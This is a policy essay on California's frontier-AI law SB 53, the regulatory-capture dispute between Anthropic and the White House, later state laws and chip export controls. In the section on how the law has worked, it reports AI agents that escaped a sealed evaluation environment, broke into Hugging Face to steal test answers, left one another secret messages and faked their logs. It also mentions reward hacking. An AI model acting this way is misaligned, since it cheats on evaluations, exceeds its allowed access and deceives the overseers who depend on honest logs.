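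SB 53 also leaves room for federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Two developers under the law

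Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Alder had $2 billion in revenue last year and Birch had $60 million. Under SB 53, both are frontier developers, but only Alder is a large frontier developer.

| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Yes | No |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
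| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against covered whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No |

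If thieves stole both companies' model weights and someone was injured as a result, Alder and Birch would each have to report the theft within 15 days. If both missed the deadline, the attorney general could seek a penalty from Alder but not from Birch, because the penalty section covers only large developers. Birch's safety staff could still sue it for retaliation. A third company with $10 billion in revenue would have none of these duties if all its models stayed below the computing threshold.

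### The endorsement and the opposition

According to a California Legislature analysis, the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and the Assembly amended it heavily on September 5, 2025. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days later. The company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised Wiener for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates that it thought had spoiled SB 1047.

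Anthropic acknowledged that the law would formalize what it and several rivals already did. The endorsement therefore committed it to little new work, although it gave up some freedom to drop those practices later. Anthropic argued for making them compulsory because, as models grow more powerful, a developer that cuts back on safety work and disclosure might gain an advantage over competitors that don't, and a legal duty would remove some of that temptation. The endorsement also hurt Anthropic politically, since White House officials already resented its lobbying against the moratorium. Sacks's attack the following month centered on whether the law favors large firms.

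Anthropic wanted three further changes. It worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and safeguards. It also thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. It did not ask for liability, which Amodei had treated as essential a year earlier. SB 53 can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that writes a weak framework and follows it can comply with the law. Anthropic's endorsement didn't mention this weakness, which the company had warned about in 2024.

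OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, arguing in a public letter to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The revenue threshold in the final law addresses much of this objection, because it leaves a company such as Birch with only a few duties. OpenAI backed the law only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

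Google, Meta and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to test their models for safety, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to put those commitments into law. Google and Meta had favored federal preemption in the moratorium debate. TechNet, Anthropic's trade association, had wanted to postpone state laws like SB 53 until national standards existed.

SB 53 passed, but legislators had weakened its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

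### How the law has worked since January 2026

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers and describes safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response.

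Anthropic kept its responsible scaling policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go beyond the law or differ from it. SB 53 requires the company to follow its compliance framework, not the voluntary policy, so it can be more ambitious in the policy without risking a penalty each time it falls short. As Anthropic said, SB 53 would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but they can still do so openly if they publish the change and a justification.

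The first public accusation of violating SB 53 was against OpenAI. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as OpenAI's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against deception, sabotage and similar behavior. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

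OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, found no ambiguity in the same documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release. The dispute showed that it is hard to hold companies to rules they write themselves, because a developer can benefit from vague wording. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

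Meanwhile, California was adding enforcement staff. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was setting up an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The xAI investigation concerned sexualized images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, a subject outside SB 53.

A security breach that summer was a much harder test of the incident rules. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of two models in a sealed environment with no internet access. Agents built on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack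 "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, in most cases death or injury, and nobody had been hurt. The fourth requires that a model deceive its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. In July, they also couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

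More evidence of deception emerged in late August, after the state official had testified. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. These findings make it easier to argue that the incident was reportable, though a lawyer would still have to show that catastrophic risk had increased. The researchers depended on OpenAI for access. They looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

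Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed, days after OpenAI did, that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Mission Local reported that SB 53 hadn't covered those incidents either, so the law Anthropic had endorsed didn't require it to tell California about its own models' break-ins. But among the changes Anthropic requested in 2025 was a power for regulators to update the rules, which could have helped the state close the gap without a new statute. Arnold and Llerena recommended much the same power.

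Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI attack. Calvin said only that California could have started setting up mandatory audits sooner. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. The state's first annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027.

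On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law, although Anthropic had named three changes it wanted before the bill passed. The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. Newsom later signed two other bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognized system of AI auditing with independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed to make.

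The Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law rather than California's. In April 2026 it joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law by xAI, Musk's AI company, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's was the only law that Trump had singled out in his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which required audits. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The agreed version left out the audit requirement. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendment in March 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy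 professionals, described the amendment as bringing New York neatly into line with California. When Hochul signed the act, IAPP noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both expressed support for it.

Illinois went further than California on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

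NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told legislators that the audit duty was impossible to meet because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. It objected that companies would still face penalties for failing to comply. Illinois partly reduced the problem by delaying the audits and having auditors check a company against its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding which tests the whole industry should use. But the delay helps only if a competent auditing profession develops by 2028.

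Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. In 2024, Anthropic was uneasy about mandatory audits because SB 1047 would have had auditors judge whether a developer took "reasonable care". But it also told Newsom that year that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, so its support for audits in 2026 fits that timetable.

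Some conservative policy analysts also came to accept this kind of regulation. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, whose analyst Will Rinehart had defended the moratorium, published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, a report on the three states' laws. Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, which spares developers one part of the patchwork of state rules they had complained about, but also means that an attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported in all three states.

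## The charge of regulatory capture through fear

The administration had complained about safety rules in general, but two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic by name of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. If he was right, Anthropic was using its disputes with the government to compete, and its independence from Washington protected little other than its market share.

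### The exchange of October 2025

On October 13, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals a "real and mysterious creature", and some people are spending heavily to convince the public that it is only a tool.

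Clark argued that developers grow AI systems more than they design them and can't fully explain the results. He recalled a blog post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, about an AI agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting certain targets, so it drove in circles to hit the same ones repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thought that developers of language models still had trouble making rewards match what they wanted. He also warned that AI systems were beginning to write parts of the code for their successors.

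Clark's policy proposals were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public's worries, and he urged people to demand information from them. To those anxious about jobs, he wrote, "Force us to share economic data", and he suggested similar demands about child safety and misbehaving models.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

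Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also thought that openness now could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one he believed had held back nuclear power.

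Bloomberg's Dave Lee wrote that the White House was targeting Anthropic for its principles, which Sacks denied. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's own strategy had been to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". He also pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. Some evidence supported his view of the company. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from White House technology events, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), and had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". But Anthropic had also praised the Action Plan and taken a Pentagon contract that summer, which a company trying to appear as Trump's enemy would have been unlikely to do.

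Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped write the Action Plan, soon joined in and accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm Greylock had invested in the company, so his praise is weak as independent evidence. Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. He added that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

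On October 21 Amodei published a statement that never named Sacks but answered him on several points:

- **Startups.** Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups, so harming them "makes no sense for us".
- **SB 53.** The law spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
- **The moratorium.** Anthropic had opposed "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's tax and spending bill, which the Senate also rejected.
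- **Partisanship.** The company had hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and its advisory council included former senior Trump officials.
- **Political bias.** A study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Claude less biased than most major competitors.
- **China.** Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, and Amodei considered chip exports a far greater danger to America's lead than a state law.

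Some of these answers are weaker than they look. Startups that buy Claude are Anthropic's customers, but Sacks was worried about startups that might compete with it. Amodei said SB 53 applied only to the very largest companies, but the law also puts lighter duties on smaller frontier developers. The moratorium was already in the bill that the House passed, and Semafor had reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against the whole bill. The answer on bias was stronger, at least for SB 53, because that law has no rules on a model's political views.

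Sacks's two sentences on X combined claims that need different evidence. He said that Anthropic caused the state bills and that the bills burden startups. His charge of regulatory capture implied that Anthropic gains from the rules, and his charge of fear-mongering implied that its warnings are insincere.

### Who was behind the state bills

Anthropic was not "principally responsible" for the increase in state legislation. States were already considering hundreds of AI bills in 2024, before Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 or opposed the moratorium. In California that year, Anthropic mainly asked for a softer SB 1047, and even then it never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

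Sacks had more reason to hold SB 53 against Anthropic than any other law. Wiener wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. One of them, Encode (2025), sent the Assembly a coalition letter of support on August 7. By August 20, two Assembly committees had approved the bill by votes of 12 to 0 and 10 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Anthropic did not endorse it until September 8. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* also records a 37 to 0 Senate vote in May. That vote is weaker evidence of independent support because it came before Newsom's working group finished the report that legislators used as the basis for the transparency duties.

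However, a company can influence a bill long before endorsing it. Amodei's remark about the revenue exemption shows that Anthropic helped shape at least one important provision. Encode said the governor's office also helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Lobbying records can't show how much each contributed. Federal disclosure forms, for example, list the bills a company lobbied on but not what it asked for.

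Critics could also point to Anthropic's announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was one of the leaders of Newsom's working group, as Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in 2025. Scholars of capture study such moves because the prospect of a job can lead officials to favor an industry. But Anthropic hired him after the group's work, and there is no evidence that he expected a job or shaped the report to please the company. The group also had other leaders, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

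Anthropic fought to preserve the states' power to regulate, so it bears some responsibility for how they used it. That responsibility is limited because the moratorium would most likely have failed anyway. Krishnan's complaint about California has more support. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that SB 53 effectively sets a national standard.

### How regulation can serve the companies it regulates

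The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. A government can offer companies favors that the market can't, such as subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products and barriers to new competitors. Stigler noted that the federal board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

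Companies win these favors because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule moves $100 million from ten million customers to five companies. Each company gains $20 million and can afford to lobby for the rule, while each customer loses $10 and may never hear about it.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why such rules often have admirable supporters. His example was laws that ban liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. A politician can repeat the Baptists' arguments in public while the bootleggers profit. Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory doesn't require the Baptists to be insincere, or even to know that the bootleggers exist, but Sacks in effect accused Anthropic of being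 both Baptist and bootlegger.

The same year, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit from a costly rule if it raises rivals' costs by more than the company's own. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to a large company's costs and $3 per unit to its smaller rivals' costs. If the rivals pass on enough of their costs to raise the market price by $2, the large company earns an extra $1 on every unit it still sells. In general, a company gains when the price rises by more than its own cost per unit.

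A fixed yearly cost, such as a compliance officer's salary, by contrast, doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it has little direct effect on prices. It protects an established company mainly by discouraging newcomers from entering the market or leading small rivals to leave it. SB 53 would therefore protect Anthropic from startups only if its duties were a heavier burden on them than on Anthropic.

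### What the rules cost a startup

Suppose an AI law costs every developer $1 million a year for lawyers, reports and staff, an invented figure. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance. A company with $20 million would spend 5%, which would be its whole profit if its margin were 5%. Anthropic would spend about 0.014%, at the rate of sales Amodei reported in October 2025. Such a law would fit Sacks's accusation well, and it would favor big companies even if its supporters had no bad intentions.

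SB 53's exemption changes the result, because the company with $20 million in revenue has no duties unless it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. Even then, it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer. Those duties would take a larger share of its revenue than the bigger company pays only if they cost more than $40,000 a year.

Even that comparison probably overstates the burden. SB 1047 paired the same computing threshold with a training cost of $100 million, and investors who can finance training on that scale can pay for a short report. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited a projection by the research group Epoch AI that only about ten models would reach the threshold by 2026, though the number would then grow quickly. Most AI startups build products on other companies' models, so the law doesn't apply to them.

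According to Brookings, some critics fear a "regulatory cliff", in which companies hold down their revenue or computing power to stay exempt. In the invented example, a company that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on a cost equal to 0.2% of that revenue, which gives it little reason to stop growing. A cost of $10 million would be a stronger deterrent. The threshold could also start to apply to companies that are young but no longer small. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state policy, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching such a threshold, but the magazine noted that a few heavily funded ones might do so soon.

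The cost of compliance is uncertain. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, including about $2 million a year for the Justice Department to hire eight people and outside consultants. It didn't estimate the cost to developers, and it was reviewing a version that still required audits.

Looking at AI safety rules in general, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that safety testing might add 0.1% to the cost of training a model. People at AI companies suggested a figure ten times higher, counting staff, complexity and delay. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, replies that compliance slows an organization by more than its direct cost. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%,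 but puts a far greater strain on the business. The objection is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to companies that need approval before they act, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to get the state's approval.

Sacks's complaint is more persuasive about state AI laws in general than about SB 53. A small company that sells hiring software may have to study Colorado's rules on high-risk systems, and California's revenue exemption doesn't protect it from those rules. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether legislators should redefine which companies the law covers, so a startup planning several years ahead can't be sure that today's exemption will last.

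### Who gains from SB 53

In June 2025, four months before Sacks did, the libertarian magazine Reason accused Anthropic of seeking protection from competition. Reason argued that the public should be skeptical whenever the head of an established company calls for more regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for international oversight of AI in 2023, and Reason saw Amodei's essay against the moratorium as another such request. It predicted that if Amodei got his way, Anthropic would have fewer competitors and less incentive to improve its products, and innovation, security and consumers would suffer.

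The general warning is sound, but Reason didn't explain how a duty to publish safety tests would keep competitors out of the market. Matthew Mittelsteadt, one of the critics it quoted, favored national transparency rules. SB 53 doesn't require a license to train or release a model, and it doesn't stop anyone from publishing model weights, which many startups rely on. It also contains none of the usual favors to an industry that Stigler described.

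One part of the law was even meant to help smaller developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) reports that Amodei himself said in August 2026 that the need for computing power tends to concentrate the AI industry. A law written to protect the largest developers would hardly offer their challengers cheaper computing power. But SB 53 only called for a proposal, and the state had to fund the plan separately.

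Anthropic does gain something from SB 53. It acknowledged that it already followed the practices the law made compulsory, while a large rival that had published less would have to catch up. Wiener's office described the aim as a "level playing field". This is a mild case of raising rivals' costs, but the rivals are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford to comply.

If SB 53 protected established companies in general, more of them would probably have wanted it. According to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major AI developer to support the bill before it passed. TechNet, a trade association Anthropic belonged to during the moratorium debate, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce. In The Hill's *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, Kirsten Martin of Carnegie Mellon University offered one reason for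 the hostility. When one major company says that regulation is acceptable, she said, it "makes everyone in the industry look selfish". Companies can also oppose a rule that would help them a little because they fear what might follow. Their opposition is therefore evidence against Sacks's account of the law, but it does not disprove it.

Business opposition also weakened the bill. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold fivefold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The industry thus obtained lighter rules for large companies in California, whereas Sacks had described an industry leader obtaining heavy rules to burden small ones.

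Researchers have worried more about that kind of influence. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. In 15 of the interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. The interviews record expert opinion and don't measure what companies achieved, but they suggest a better version of Sacks's complaint about fear. Anthropic talks a great deal about catastrophe, and SB 53 covers catastrophe but not discrimination or lost jobs. A company that draws legislators' attention to some dangers may draw it away from others, even if it gains no protection from startups.

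Stigler's theory also applies to companies that want less regulation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all asked Washington to override state laws, which would have benefited them considerably. When Sacks accused Anthropic, Gizmodo pointed out that he had made his fortune largely by investing in technology companies. In November 2025 he discussed the "regulatory capture playbook" on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, according to a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). 404 Media thought many of the AI industry's critics would agree with him that talk of danger is self-serving, but found the argument less compelling from a man who had gained influence over AI policy by working for the president. Sacks's interests are a reason to check his claims, as Amodei's are, but they don't make the claims false.

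Sacks later made a more careful argument on a podcast in March 2026. He allowed that Anthropic might have ideological motives and not be trying to shut out competitors, but he still called its approach regulatory capture because "it plays into the hands of the big companies", as MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported. This version can be tested without knowing Anthropic's motives. However, Sacks was objecting to a system in which companies would need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips. Such a system could delay newcomers in a way that SB 53 can't, and his objection became more relevant when Anthropic proposed stricter federal rules later in 2026.

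### Whether the warnings are sincere

The best evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings is how long they have been giving them. Clark and Amodei published their post about the boat more than four years before Anthropic existed, when they could not have used it to sell Claude or burden Claude's competitors. They have since raised the same underlying worry about far more powerful systems.

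In spring 2025, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast had suggested that Anthropic had a commercial motive for its warnings, which they said coincided with its fundraising. Mowshowitz replied in *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* (2025) that the company had just closed a funding round when Amodei gave his prominent warning about jobs. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had for a while mostly been playing down existential risk in public. People who shared his fears had criticized Anthropic for saying too little, which fits poorly with the claim that it profits from alarm. But the timing of a single funding round proves little, because Anthropic raises money so often that the next round is never far away.

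Warnings can also work as advertising, because customers and investors may conclude that an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous is also powerful enough to be valuable. In his essay, Clark praises the coding skills of Anthropic's latest model just before he expresses alarm that it seemed aware of being a tool. He also wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". In context, he was predicting that public opinion would soon drive AI policy, and he wanted disclosure rules in place before that happened, though a suspicious reader could take the remark as a plan to exploit fear.

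Anthropic's warnings have also hurt the company by annoying officials who control contracts and permits, and Mowshowitz thought that antagonizing the White House was plainly bad for business. In principle, a company that takes a position against its own interests is more likely to mean it. But Albergotti had suggested in Semafor that Anthropic's stance might help it attract researchers who admire its principles and leave it better placed under the next president. An observer who sees only the company's behavior can't tell whether it is sacrificing its interests or expecting to benefit years later.

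Direct evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately intend is scarce and poor. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Sacks then pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Amodei did say that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. SB 53 does exempt small companies, but its text doesn't show why Amodei wanted an exemption. Internal emails or drafts might, but no investigation of the SB 53 campaign has made any public.

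Anthropic's founders may well have had both sincere and commercial motives from the start. They left OpenAI because they thought AI was dangerous, then built a company whose appeal to employees and customers depends partly on that belief. People who find the danger exaggerated are less likely to work there. Those who stay have good commercial reasons not to change their minds, so the company's convictions and interests can align without anyone lying. Mowshowitz, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, thought its lobbying was meant partly to benefit humanity and partly to benefit Anthropic.

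Clark's fears could also be sincere but mistaken. Semafor described a possible future in which models keep improving but remain too unreliable for simple tasks, so researchers have to make them more predictable and end up with a much safer kind of AI.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is a poor test of its motives because the law required so little of it. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals, with no obvious gain in reputation or sales, would be a better test.

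## Chip exports to China

Chip exports are a harder test of Anthropic's motives than SB 53 was. Since early 2025, the company has asked the US government for tighter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, while the Trump administration has at times loosened existing limits. Such limits reduce Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia is a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it.

### What the chips do and how the controls work

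A developer trains a model by running calculations on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, while a cluster of 2,500 would need more than three years. Developers also need chips to serve customers and test research ideas, so a company that is short of chips falls behind in all three areas.

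The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export controls on chips. A seller needs a licence to send chips above a certain performance level to China, or to a company headquartered there, wherever it operates. The government can therefore open or close the Chinese market by changing how it treats licence applications.

Until November 2026, the controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could legally rent thousands of them in a foreign data center. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

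### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world through its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Close allies faced few restrictions, while about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained almost completely cut off. The roughly 150 countries in between faced limits that Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* called "byzantine". Microsoft, which sells computing power worldwide, objected in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that the rule would help China spread its own AI technology, as China had done with 5G mobile networks.

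Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter. Buyers in the middle group could obtain the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued for a lower limit, because smugglers could split a large order into several orders small enough to need no license. But the company also wanted middle-group countries with secure data centers to get more chips through agreements between governments.

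Anthropic cited processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and packed alongside live lobsters as evidence of smuggling. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said American firms should focus on innovation.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration sided with the rule's critics and announced that it would rescind it. The government never enforced the rule.

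### Nvidia's sales under Trump

Trump kept Nvidia's best chips out of China but changed course on weaker ones. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier export limits. It has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, a later and stronger version of the H100, but its memory is more than 80% as fast. That makes it much more useful for running models than for training them. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales there. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

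On December 2, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He was one of the former Biden officials whose hiring had annoyed the White House, but he told senators that Biden had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect America's lead. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, praised the administration for withholding Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and urged it to withhold the H200 too. Six days later, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

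At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called selling chips to China "a bit like selling nuclear weapons" to North Korea (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm*). The comparison reflects how much military power he expects from AI, but chips also have many ordinary uses, and the dispute is about how to weigh those against the dangerous ones.

By the autumn, Nvidia was selling $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in a single quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company then stopped shipping them, although it still had US approval. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, during a board investigation into claims by unnamed US officials that he had been romantically involved with a woman working for Chinese intelligence. China denied the spying allegations (*US moves to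 block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

On November 16 the administration announced a rule to close the remote-access loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know that it will supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though American companies operating there are exempt. The same document formally repealed the diffusion rule, but its licensing requirements for third countries brought back part of the previous administration's approach to keeping computing power from China.

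In May, Anthropic had called for limits on foreign data center access, but there is no evidence that its lobbying produced the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points to worldwide attention to chip diversion and the prospect of close congressional oversight. Administration officials were divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

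### The case for selling

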